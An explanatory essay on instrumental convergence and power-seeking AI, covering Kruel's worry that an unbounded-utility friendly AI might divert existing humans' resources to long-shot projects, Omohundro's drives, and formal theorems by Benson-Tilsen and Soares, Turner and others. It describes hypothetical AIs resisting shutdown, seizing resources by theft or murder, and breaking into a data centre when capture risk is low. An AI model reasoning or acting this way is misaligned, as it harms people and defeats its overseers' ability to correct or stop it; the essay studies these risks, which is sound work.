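# Convergent Instrumental Goals, Unbounded Utility and the Resources of Existing Humans

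## The question and the concepts behind it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals (things an agent values for their own sake) give reason to pursue the same instrumental goals (things an agent pursues because they help to achieve a final goal). The standard example is acquiring resources such as matter, energy, computing power and money, because an agent with almost any final goal can use more of them. Most writing on the subject concerns why AI systems that are indifferent to people might take the resources people live on. A narrower question is whether an AI that does care about people might also do this. If it values good lives without any upper limit, would it take resources from people already alive for a project that is unlikely to succeed but could create vastly more good lives?

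Alexander Kruel, writing as XiXiDu, raised an early version of this question on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, in a post titled *Should we discount extraordinary implications?* He credits an exchange between Louie Helm and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, with prompting the post. This may have been their exchange under Helm's (2011) year-end appeal for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on making smarter-than-human AI benefit humanity. Karnofsky complained in the comments that Helm had misdescribed his position. He said he wanted extraordinary evidence for extraordinary claims, which is not the same as disregarding them. If so, Kruel's post dates from about the end of 2011.

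The case for giving to such a charity was that a catastrophe caused by AI could destroy the whole human future as well as the people alive at the time, so even a small reduction in the risk seemed to outweigh anything else a donor might buy. Kruel did not dispute this, but it troubled him because he could not see where the reasoning would stop. If humanity succeeds in building a friendly AI, each person stands to consume an enormous amount of resources before the universe runs down. He asked whether, by the same reasoning, those people should donate their resources to the AI so that it could find a way to "travel back in time, leave the universe or hack the matrix". (Hacking the matrix means breaking out of a computer simulation, if that is what the universe is.) Kruel wrote that anything that averted the end of the universe and let the AI support many more agents would have "effectively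 infinite expected utility".

Kruel made the same complaint in a comment on another LessWrong post, Phil Goetz's *Rationalists don’t care about the future*, where he asked, "At what point are we going to enjoy life?" He argued that someone who pays to bring about a galactic civilisation would have just as much reason, once living in it, to give up computing power to overcome the heat death of the universe, the state in which no usable energy remains.

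Goetz had mostly been worried about the opposite. He assumed that an agent discounts future utility exponentially, while a civilisation that spreads no faster than light gains stars only as a power of time. The discount eventually outpaces this growth, so the distant future hardly counts. Goetz calculated that if the weight of utility halves every ten years, nearly all the value falls in the first decade. His formula actually puts about 3 per cent in the first decade and about 97 per cent in the first century, which doesn't change his conclusion. But he added that an agent which does care about the future has the reverse problem, because the far future then "overwhelms any considerations about the present". His example was a friendly AI that kills 90 per cent of the people on Earth because they pose a threat during a precarious transition. Kruel's question belongs to this undiscounted case,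 in which a good life counts equally whenever someone lives it.

In Kruel's version, people weigh the argument themselves and decide whether to donate. The version in which the AI takes the resources goes further than Kruel did, because the AI weighs the argument and acts on its conclusion whether or not the people agree.

### Expected utility

A utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is by some agent's lights. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over the action's possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability:

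EU(action) = Σ probability(outcome) × utility(outcome)

An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that always chooses the available action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose an agent maximises expected utility and counts each good life as one unit. It can spend its resources on 1,000 people, who will then certainly live well, or on a project that has a one-in-a-million chance of making 10 billion good lives possible and achieves nothing if it fails. The expected utility of supporting the 1,000 people is 1 × 1,000 = 1,000. The expected utility of the project is 0.000001 × 10,000,000,000 = 10,000. The agent therefore picks the project, even though it will almost certainly fail. A low chance of success only reduces a project's expected utility in proportion, so a large enough payoff can always make up for it.

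In this example, the agent's final goal is good lives, and it wants resources only as a means to that goal. An agent with a very different final goal would also want resources. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares credit Steve Omohundro with the argument that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would, by default, have incentives to amass resources.

### Friendly AI and what people would want

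In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) argue that a superintelligent machine with almost any final goal would seek the resources that people depend on. It would also recognise that people object, and would treat them as a threat to its plans. None of this requires malice, or even consciousness. For example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi would have a use for people's electricity even if it had no feelings about them.

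Muehlhauser and Bostrom propose building a Friendly AI, a hypothetical powerful AI whose final goals come from human values and are good for humans. They favour giving it a procedure for working out what people would value if they knew more and were wiser, rather than the values people hold now. If the ancient Greeks had built such a machine and given it their own values, they would have made slavery permanent, and there is no reason to think that people today have finished making moral progress.

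Yudkowsky (2004) had developed the best-known proposal of this kind, coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would extrapolate people's wishes by estimating what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It would then act on those extrapolated wishes where they cohere, meaning where different people's wishes agree. Yudkowsky warned that the phrase "artificial intelligence" was misleading here and that "really powerful optimization process" would be more accurate. He meant something that steers the world towards outcomes and need not resemble a kindly person.

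The question is harder for a Friendly AI than for the pi machine, which gives up nothing it values when it takes a city's power supply. A Friendly AI would give up something it values, because its utility function already includes the welfare of existing humans (the people alive when the AI gains control of resources, as opposed to people who might be created later). An argument that it would take their resources therefore has to count the loss to them in full and show that something else outweighs it, rather than assume the AI is indifferent to them. Coherent extrapolated volition doesn't settle the question by definition either, because wiser people might want their AI to try to outlast the stars no matter what is lost, or they might want it never to touch what belongs to someone else.

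### Bounded, unbounded, satiable and risk-averse

One reply to Kruel blamed "some combination of allowing unbounded utilities, and assuming utility is linear". These are separate properties, and it matters a lot which of them an AI has. Let w be the amount of resources an agent uses for its final goal, and u the utility it gets from them. Four simple formulas cover the cases.

- **u = w** is unbounded and risk-neutral. Unbounded means that for every value, however high, some possible outcome exceeds it. Risk-neutral means that only the average amount of resources matters, because each unit adds as much as the one before.
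- **u = ln(1 + w)** is unbounded and risk-averse. The natural logarithm, ln, grows without limit but ever more slowly. An agent that is risk-averse in resources prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average amount, because each further unit adds less utility.
- **u = 1 − e^(−w)** is bounded and never satiated. Its values stay below 1 however large w becomes. Ten units of resources already bring it to 0.99995, and an eleventh still adds a little.
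- **u = min(w, 1)** is satiable. It equals w up to one unit and stays at 1 from then on, so a finite amount of resources achieves the goal completely and more resources add nothing.

The pi machine illustrates the last distinction. The goal "calculate the first billion decimals" is satiable, at least if nothing counts beyond having the digits, whereas "calculate as many decimals as possible", with every digit counting equally, is unbounded.

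The four agents choose differently between one unit of resources for certain and a gamble. The table gives the expected utility of each option. An agent that loses a gamble is left with nothing.

| Utility function | One unit for certain | Even chance of two units | One chance in 1,000 of a million units |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = w | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| u = ln(1 + w) | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.014 |
| u = 1 − e^(−w) | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.001 |
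| u = min(w, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |

The coin toss yields the same amount on average as the sure unit, so the linear agent is indifferent and the other three decline the toss. (A bounded or satiable agent can also be risk-averse.) Only the linear agent takes the small chance of a million units.

Risk aversion alone doesn't keep an agent away from long shots if someone can keep raising the prize. The logarithmic agent accepts one chance in 1,000 once the prize passes about 2^1000 units, a number with 302 digits. That prize is absurdly large, but in theory a large enough prize exists for every probability above zero. The agent with u = 1 − e^(−w) would refuse one chance in 1,000 at any prize, because even an infinite amount of resources would have an expected utility of only 0.001, against 0.63 for the sure unit.

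Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 50 would not change its choices, so what matters in these formulas is whether a limit exists, not that the limit is 1. An unbounded utility function also does not guarantee that an agent can reach unlimited utility. If the universe holds a finite amount of usable energy, w has a maximum, and so does the linear agent's utility. This is why the end of the universe matters so much in Kruel's question. A way to escape it would raise that maximum, and an agent with u = w would value the escape in proportion to the additional w it made possible.

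### The argument in six premises

Kruel never wrote his worry out as a formal argument. In the discussion under *Should we discount extraordinary implications?*, Yudkowsky told him that anyone who rejects a conclusion should be able to say where the argument for it goes wrong. Kruel answered that he couldn't, and could only voice his discomfort. Here is one way to set out his worry step by step, for the case in which the AI takes the resources.

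1. The AI maximises expected utility.
2. Its utility function is unbounded, and its utility rises with something that resources can buy, such as good lives.
3. Some speculative project (one with a very small or unknown chance of success and an enormous payoff if it succeeds) has a payoff large enough to outweigh its improbability.
4. More resources always raise that project's expected payoff.
5. The resources that existing humans use would add more expected utility in the project than they add where they are.
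6. Nothing else in the AI's goals or agreements protects the humans' share.

Conclusion: the AI diverts the humans' resources to the project.

A little algebra shows how the premises fit together. Write R for all the resources within the AI's reach, h for the share that existing humans use, and V for the utility of leaving that share with them. Let p(r) be the project's chance of success if it receives an amount r, and let B be the utility of success. (Extra resources might also make B larger. Holding it fixed keeps the comparison simple.) If the AI leaves the humans' share alone, its expected utility is V + p(R − h) × B. If it takes the share, its expected utility is p(R) × B. Taking comes out ahead when

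[p(R) − p(R − h)] × B > V

The bracket is the extra chance of success that the humans' resources would add, and by premise 4 it is greater than zero. By premise 2 the AI's preferences put no upper limit on B, and by premise 3 the world contains a project with a correspondingly large B. Premise 5 is the inequality. By premise 1 the AI acts on the result, and by premise 6 no other consideration affects its decision, such as a promise to the humans, a rule against theft, or a separate weight on the people who already exist.

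Suppose there are ten billion existing humans, the AI counts each of their lives as one unit, and they would lose everything, so V is 10^10. Suppose also that their resources would raise the project's chance of success by only one in 10^20. The AI then takes the resources if success would bring more than 10^30 good lives. An unbounded utility function has no upper limit that would rule out such a number.

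Premise 5 is stronger than premise 3. The AI might have good reason to spend nearly all its resources on a project, but not the last small share. If existing humans use a billionth of the total, and the project would do about as well without that billionth, the bracketed term is close to zero and the AI may do better to leave those humans alone.

The severity of the conclusion depends on what h includes. Kruel was thinking of everything a person might consume between now and the last age of the universe, which is far more than anyone needs to live well this century. An AI that took only that distant surplus could leave people comfortable for a very long time, but one that took farmland and power stations would kill them. The inequality covers both cases, but V is much larger in the second, so the project must offer more value to satisfy it. In Kruel's own version, with donors, premise 1 applies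 to the people instead. They do the calculation, accept the result and give h away. Premise 6 is then unnecessary, because protections against the AI don't stop anyone from making a gift.

Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that you can find every premise of a long argument likely and still think the conclusion unlikely. If each of the six premises independently had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only 53 per cent. That figure is only an illustration, because the premises are not independent (premise 5 could hardly be true if premise 3 were false). A false premise would not prove that people are safe, since an AI with a bounded utility function might still take their resources for a project with ordinary odds of success.

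## Why agents with different goals would seek the same resources

Kruel's worry applies only if an AI that values good lives also has reason to want more resources than it already holds. The best-known argument that it would is in the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008), which presents resource acquisition as one of a handful of "drives" that advanced AI systems would share. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so his claim allows for AIs that don't seek more resources because their designers took deliberate steps to prevent it.

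### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro's running example is a robot that cares only about playing chess. He explained how each drive would apply to it in a conference talk, whose transcript appeared as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

Omohundro began with self-improvement. Improving a chess algorithm takes effort once but benefits every later game, so a robot that looks ahead will value such a change highly. He doubted that designers could prevent this for long. If they made the robot averse to editing its own code, it could build a second machine and run the improved program there. But an edit that subtly changed the robot's goals would also have lasting effects, making its whole future worse by its present standards. The robot therefore has reason to study its own design and write its goals down explicitly before changing anything. Lawfare's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* disputes this drive in particular,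 arguing that the incentives are more complicated than the classic accounts assume.

Omohundro also expected such systems to become more rational, meaning closer to maximising expected utility. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel and never ending up better off. Other agents can make money from inconsistencies like this. A system that inspects its own design can look for all such mistakes, whereas markets and natural selection only create pressure to fix those that a competitor is already exploiting. This gives some support, though perhaps not much, to premise 1 of the argument, that the AI maximises expected utility. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) pointed out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent with some incoherent beliefs loses little by keeping them if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker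 who could exploit them, and it avoids the work of fixing them.

Agents also have reason to protect their goals. If an arsonist persuades a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books, the agent will work against what it used to value, so it has reason to guard its utility function while it still loves books. Omohundro allowed for some odd exceptions. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to need, and an agent facing enemies might give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would set back its other goals, and let them see it as a deterrent. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) puts the argument into mathematical form and identifies a more basic condition. The ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees what a modification would lead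 to and judges that future by its current utility function. An agent that judged the future by whatever utility function it would have by then could switch to a goal that is easier to achieve.

A related danger is counterfeit utility. Suppose the robot counts its wins in a memory register, and its designers carelessly define its utility as the number in that register. The easiest plan is then to raise the number without playing any chess. Omohundro compared this to the rats that pressed a lever wired to their pleasure centres and ignored food. A robot whose utility depends on real games gains nothing from a false count and has reason to protect the register.

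Self-protection follows from the same kind of reasoning. A robot whose goal is to win games can't win them when it is switched off, so it has reason to stop people from switching it off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this, while some adults at his lectures had stood up and screamed at him.

Omohundro used "resources" to mean space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he argued that the chess robot would benefit from more computing power, which it could get by breaking into computers. It would also benefit from money to buy chess books and hire tutors, which it could get by robbing banks. It would prefer to get these things early, so that it could use them for longer and keep others from using them. Most resources are in space, so such an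 agent has a motive to explore and to reach each new place before anyone else does.

Omohundro lists "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder" as ways to get resources that somebody else already owns. The robot picks whichever gets it the most resources, and nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

Agents also have reason to use the resources they already have more efficiently. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", an agent should divide its resources among its subsystems so that one more unit would add the same expected utility in any of them. If a unit would add more in another subsystem, the agent moves it there. Premise 5 of the argument extends this principle beyond the AI's own subsystems to include existing humans among the competing uses of each unit.

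Omohundro proposed counteracting the drives by giving AI systems cooperative goals and by setting up laws and enforcement like those that restrain human sociopaths. A Friendly AI would be an ambitious version of the first approach.

### Does someone have to build the drives in?

Kruel thought the whole idea was mistaken. Everyone in the debate agreed that an AI would not be friendly unless its programmers specified friendliness in detail, and he asked why self-improvement or resource acquisition should be any different. He regarded general intelligence as a mere potential, which an agent uses only as far as something in its design prompts it to. A human infant without hunger, pain or a wish for status would have the capacity to grow rich but no reason to do so. An AI told to reach Africa, but not how or when, might wait for continental drift to take it there. Kruel didn't think this would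 be stupid, because an AI has no preference for speed unless someone gives it one.

The usual explanation is that an agent that ranks plans by their outcomes finds the useful steps by itself. Programmers tell a chess program what checkmate is, and it works out the moves. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, compares this to buying plane tickets. Nearly all airline passengers have bought tickets because they wanted to get somewhere, not because they have a drive to buy tickets. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* similarly argues that an AI can investigate things because the answers are useful, without valuing discovery for its own sake.

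The trip to Africa is similar. Suppose the AI gets 100 units of utility on arrival, and each year it has a one-in-ten-million chance of breaking down for good. Waiting a year lowers its expected utility from 100 to 99.99999. The loss is tiny, but if the plans are otherwise equal, an expected-utility maximiser will leave now, even though it was not told to hurry. If it waited ten million years for the continents to move, it would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving.

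Kruel granted that an expected-utility maximiser would behave like this. He doubted that anyone would build one by accident, and expected people to run into serious trouble with a less sophisticated system long before then. This disagreement is about what people will build, whereas the argument in six premises assumes a maximiser from the start, so the reply succeeds there. Kruel's own worry about the heat death also requires a maximiser, since an AI content to drift to Africa would be unlikely to try to outlast the stars.

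Part of his objection still holds. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, argues that an optimisation algorithm has no use or meaning outside the search space in which people have defined its goal. An ordinary chess program searches only through legal chess moves, so it will never consider getting more memory, however fast its computer. Omohundro's robot is different because its options include acting on the world. Arbital accepts a limit of this kind. An agent won't see computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and performs better with more hardware, or unless training has repeatedly rewarded behaviour that led to more hardware.

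*AI prediction case study 5* separates two claims in its assessment of Omohundro's paper. The weaker claim is that an AI of a generic design could end up with these drives, and the case study finds strong evidence for it. The stronger claim is that such an AI very likely would end up with them. Kruel's objection barely affects the weaker claim, but it is a fair reason to ask for more evidence for the stronger one.

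### When it pays to acquire resources first

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records another objection, that an AI doesn't need to acquire resources if it can reach its goals without them. Whether they are still worth acquiring depends on how much they would help, compared with the effort and risk of getting them.

Three hypothetical agents each have 100 days to work. One makes 1,000 paperclips a day, one proves two theorems a day, and one cures 50 patients a day. Each gets utility in proportion to its output and would work twice as fast with twice the resources. Doubling its resources takes an agent ten days, during which it can do no other work.

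| Agent | Total if it starts at once | Total if it doubles first |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maker | 100,000 paperclips | 180,000 paperclips |
| Theorem prover | 200 theorems | 360 theorems |
| Disease curer | 5,000 patients | 9,000 patients |

An agent making paperclips, one proving theorems and one treating patients should each double their speed first if they have enough time left. If an agent has T days left and doubling takes d days, starting at once gives it T days' worth of output at the original speed, and doubling first gives it 2 × (T − d). Doubling first produces more whenever d is less than half of T. That condition doesn't depend on what the agent is trying to achieve, which is why such different goals lead to the same first step.

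The agents needn't stop at one doubling, either. If each doubling takes another ten days, k doublings give 2^k × (100 − 10k) days' worth of output. This peaks at 5,120, after eight or nine doublings. The paperclip maker would then spend at least 80 of its 100 days making no paperclips, and still finish with 5.12 million of them. Someone who looked in on day 60 would see an agent piling up resources and could not tell which of the three it was. (In reality, later doublings would probably take longer as the easy supplies ran out.)

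Small changes can reverse the result. If the paperclip maker has a 15-day deadline, it makes 15,000 paperclips by starting at once but only 10,000 by doubling its resources first.

Or suppose that the disease curer can only double its computing power by breaking into a data centre, with an even chance that the owners catch it and shut it down before it has cured anyone. Its expected total falls from 9,000 patients to 4,500, fewer than the 5,000 it could cure by starting at once. Breaking in is the worse choice whenever the risk of capture is above about 44 per cent. A more capable agent might face a risk of only 5 per cent and go ahead, so the data centre is safe only as long as its owners are good at catching intruders.

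A satiable goal can also make doubling pointless. If the theorem prover's goal is to prove only 30 theorems, it finishes on day 15 if it starts at once, but not until halfway through day 18 if it doubles first.

Satiable goals give less protection than this suggests, though. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it can use more resources to keep checking. Each check raises its confidence by less than the one before, but its confidence can always rise a little more. The agent therefore keeps checking, even if it has already met its goal, as long as it gives up nothing by acquiring resources and has no better use for its time.

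Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis allows for all these cases, because it claims only that the same instrumental goals help in a wide range of situations and that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom thought "drive" was a misleading word for such goals because it suggests an urge. Filing a tax return is useful to people with very different aims, but no one would say humans have a drive to do it. David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the use of the instrumental convergence thesis in arguments about AI risk.

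In his account, whether resources are worth acquiring depends on what an agent can do with them and how hard they are to obtain. An agent with primitive technology may have no use for a spare asteroid, but one with mature technology could turn it into computers, defences or living beings, and could easily use more than one planet's worth of material.

Acquiring resources may also become much easier. Bostrom describes von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from whatever they find. By launching one successful probe, an agent could gradually collect the resources of much of the observable universe, assuming that nobody lives there. This would take so little effort that barely useful resources would be worth collecting. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to defend the planet and to compute better ways of running it.

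Discounting the future would not necessarily stop this expansion. Goetz had combined an exponential discount with growth limited by the speed of light and concluded that the distant future hardly counts. Bostrom starts from the same assumptions but finds that the agent keeps expanding. The discount shrinks the present value of what a probe will collect in 100 million years and the present value of the resources used to launch it by the same factor.

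An agent that arrives late may find that others have already claimed every resource within reach, and Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how the presence of other powerful agents would change the reasoning. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) uses an economic model of a paperclip-making AI to show conditions under which the AI takes over all resources, but the outcome can depend on how AI systems improve themselves.

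### A formal model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned Omohundro's argument into theorems. They divide the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. The agent has a pool of resources. At every time step it assigns some of them to each region and chooses an action there. The resources it assigns determine which actions it can take, although doing nothing is always possible. An action can change the region's state, use up resources and yield new ones. The agent's utility is a sum of separate scores for the final state of each region:

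U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i and Uᵢ is the score the agent gives it. The agent chooses the sequence of actions with the highest total score. Regions affect one another only through the shared pool of resources, for example when energy from one region powers work in another.

An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same score. Anything it does there serves only its goals elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also define a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that returns whatever resources it uses and yields some new ones. An example is building solar panels, which takes energy but later produces more than it used.

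Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, and let u be the best total it can achieve in all the other regions without drawing on region i. Suppose also that a cheap lunch in region i would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere that is worth more than u. By the theorem, every optimal strategy then takes resources from region i. Leaving the region alone can't be optimal because it yields at most u plus the agent's fixed score for region i, and the agent can get more than u plus the same fixed score by using the region.

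The theorem guarantees only that the agent takes at least one action in the region that yields resources, which in the real world might mean installing one solar panel on an empty roof. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy universe to explore how much further an agent might go. Each region is a row of cells that contain 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X, or it can use one unit to flip a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and gives each region a weight that sets how much the 1s there count. If one region has a weight of zero and there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, the agent burns every cell in that region, or all but one.

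Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an indifferent agent can take Earth's resources as well as those in space. They are answering critics who suggested that a powerful AI would leave people alone because space holds so many resources. The agent would spare Earth only if stripping it used up more resources than it yielded, which they find implausible. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it hold roughly another 100 million. In their model, an agent does trade with humans, but only for as long as trading gets it more than taking would. Other critics had argued that trade and cooperation are convergent goals too.

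### Why a Friendly AI is a different case

Arbital includes a Friendly superintelligence among the agents that want matter and energy, because it could use more of both to build a larger and longer-lived civilisation. But the utility it assigns to the region where humans live depends heavily on what happens to those humans, so the theorem about indifferent agents doesn't apply to it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove a theorem about agents that care what happens in the human region. Let Δ be the largest difference that the state of that region could make to the agent's utility. If resources from the region would raise the agent's utility elsewhere by more than Δ, every optimal strategy still takes some of them. This is nearly the same test as the inequality in the six-premise argument, [p(R) − p(R − h)] × B > V. The left side is the gain elsewhere, and V, the utility of leaving the humans'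 share with them, corresponds to Δ. An agent that cares about people therefore needs a larger gain to justify taking their resources, but a large enough gain is still sufficient.

The toy universe shows how an agent can sacrifice something it values. Suppose region A has a weight of 1 and a single cell that holds a 1, while region B has a weight of 3 and a single cell that holds a 0. The agent burns the cell in A and uses the energy to flip the cell in B, which raises its total from 1 to 3. Now add region C, with a weight of 2 and a single cell that holds a 0. The agent does better to burn the cell in C instead, because it can then flip the cell in B and keep the 1 in A, for a total of 4.

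The abundance of resources in space gives a friendly AI some reason to leave people's resources alone, though it gives an indifferent AI none. If there is plenty of unused fuel, burning what people live on would add little to the AI's project and harm them greatly. A friendly AI would do so only if unused fuel ran short, or if the project were so valuable that even a slight improvement in its chances outweighed the harm to them.

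We can't use the model to determine whether any project is that valuable. The agent knows exactly what each action will do, so the model excludes gambles with a small chance of a very large payoff. The model also has finitely many possible states, which limits the gain elsewhere, whereas an unbounded utility function would set no such limit.

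## How much the theorems on power-seeking prove

Benson-Tilsen and Soares worked out what an agent would do if we already knew its goals. Nobody knows what goals future AI systems will have, so other researchers have tried to prove something about nearly all goals at once. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) showed that for most goals, in a particular sense of "most", the best plan keeps the agent running and its options open. If this held for real AI systems, it would support one part of Kruel's argument, that an AI that values good lives will also want more resources. It would not establish how badly the AI would want them, and much of the criticism is about that.

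### The theorem in a small case

Turner and colleagues study an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent follows the plan that earns the most reward over time, where later rewards may count for less.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses a very small decision tree based on the video game Pac-Man as an example. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can choose a cherry or an apple. The tree has three end states, and the reward function can assign any number to each, regardless of the game's usual scoring.

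Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by the best value an agent can attain from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose each end state has a random reward between 0 and 1. A dead Pac-Man gets whatever reward death happens to carry, which averages 1/2. A Pac-Man who can still choose takes the better fruit, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3. With 99 fruits the average would be 0.99. (The full definition leaves out the reward for the agent's present state, which it can no longer affect, and rescales the total so that it stays finite.)

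These figures depend on how we pick the random rewards. If every reward function on the list favoured death, death would have the most power. Turner and colleagues get around this with a symmetry argument. They take any three rewards, say 10, 5 and 0, and assign them to the end states in every possible way.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
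| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is optimal in four of the six ways to assign the rewards. Whenever death has the highest reward, swapping its reward with the cherry's gives the cherry the highest reward, and swapping it with the apple's gives the apple the highest. This holds for any three different numbers.

The general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. Suppose that relabelling some states would turn the options after one action into a subset of the options after the other. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the action with more options as favour the other. Models usually represent shutdown as a single state the agent can never leave, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward tends to avoid it, while an agent that cares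 only about its next reward has no such tendency.

So "most reward functions" means most rearrangements of each reward function, with every rearrangement counted equally, not most of the reward functions that engineers are likely to write. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. A designer who wants Pac-Man to die will assign the ghost a reward of 10, and the four rows of the table that favour survival won't affect what Pac-Man does.

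An option that gives an agent more power isn't always more likely to be the best choice. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, going north gives the agent more power than going north-east (3/4 against 2/3), but north-east is the better choice with probability 2/3 when rewards are random. Going north keeps three end states within reach and going north-east keeps only two of them, but north is the longer route to those two, so it is better only if the agent wants the third.

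To have power, an agent also has to know how to use its options. Anyone buying a lottery ticket could pick the winning one, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore also define power relative to the plans an agent knows how to find.

The theorem concerns options and shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they don't yet understand when power-seeking would disempower other agents.

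### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real agents rarely find the best possible plan. Turner and Tadepalli showed that the argument still works for such agents if their decision procedure is "retargetable". Roughly, this means that for every setting that makes the procedure choose death, some rearrangement of that setting makes it choose survival. If each such setting has n distinct rearrangements of this kind, then at least n times as many settings lead it to choose survival as death.

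The procedure doesn't have to be intelligent. For example, a Pac-Man could have a dial numbered from 1 to 6 and walk into the ghost only when it shows 1. He doesn't maximise anything, but he survives on five of the six settings. The theorem doesn't apply to a Pac-Man who walks into the ghost whatever the dial shows, because he isn't retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods produce more retargetable agents. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an older learning algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room, so no reward placed outside that room can change what it learns. An algorithm that explores the whole level can learn to fetch whatever its designers reward, including things it can get only by surviving for a long time. On this view, weak agents pose little risk of seeking power mainly because they are not good at it.

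Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add the effect of training. They assume that an agent learns a goal that fits its behaviour in training, and point out that many goals may fit. In the game CoinRun, the coin always sat at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

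Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Training doesn't determine the rewards of states the agent has never visited, so they can rearrange those rewards and the goal will still be consistent with training. If carrying on gives access to n states that the agent can keep returning to, and the agent gives enough weight to later rewards, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals consistent with training favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90 per cent.

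This result rests on two strong assumptions: that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, and that it can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training. Together, these treat training as having no influence on what the agent does in new situations. But learning can carry over to new situations, as when a child who has learned not to steal from three shops also doesn't steal from a fourth, which is what usually happens.

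*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws a modest conclusion from Turner and colleagues' original work. The theorem shows that seeking power can be the best policy even by a standard that places no value on power itself, but it doesn't establish that every trained system will seek power.

### Useful things that aren't worth pursuing

Bostrom infers directly that because certain things would help with many goals, many agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks this is a bad inference. He says a billion dollars would help him with his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway.

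In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a perfectly rational superintelligence, which he calls Sia, would do if its desires were random. Each way the world could turn out gets a random number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. These numbers are independent of one another and have the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it.

In any one-off choice between two options, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one is seizing the power grid and the other is dancing.

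If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and she has three or more options, she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an option that leads to one world for certain is that world's utility, which could be very high or very low. A gamble over many worlds averages their utilities, so its expected utility usually falls near the middle and is seldom the highest. In Gallow's illustration, the chances of her choosing each of three options are 38, 33 and 29 per cent. Gallow also proves that each of n options has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being chosen. With three options, each has at least a 25 per cent chance, so none can have more than a 50 per cent chance.

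Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources leaves less to chance than other options do. Developing new technology might well leave more to chance.

Sia has two more biases when she makes choices in sequence. In many simple cases she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them, which supports one of Bostrom's conjectures. She also favours choices that lead to further choices. Suppose she can take the one prize on offer today or wait and choose from four others tomorrow. Today's prize has a one in five chance of being her favourite, so the probability that she waits is 80 per cent. Gallow accepts this arithmetic, which is the same as in the Pac-Man example.

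Gallow doesn't accept that a bias towards more choices amounts to a bias towards survival or resources. Suppose Sia, an agent with random desires, can either stay safely alive, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. She is more likely to play, because playing leads to more possible choices later. Killing off humanity might also leave her with fewer choices, because agents keep forcing decisions on each other. In a reply to readers, Gallow added that the biases he identifies can conflict, since a path with more choices may also be less predictable, and that he didn't know which would be stronger in the case they had raised.

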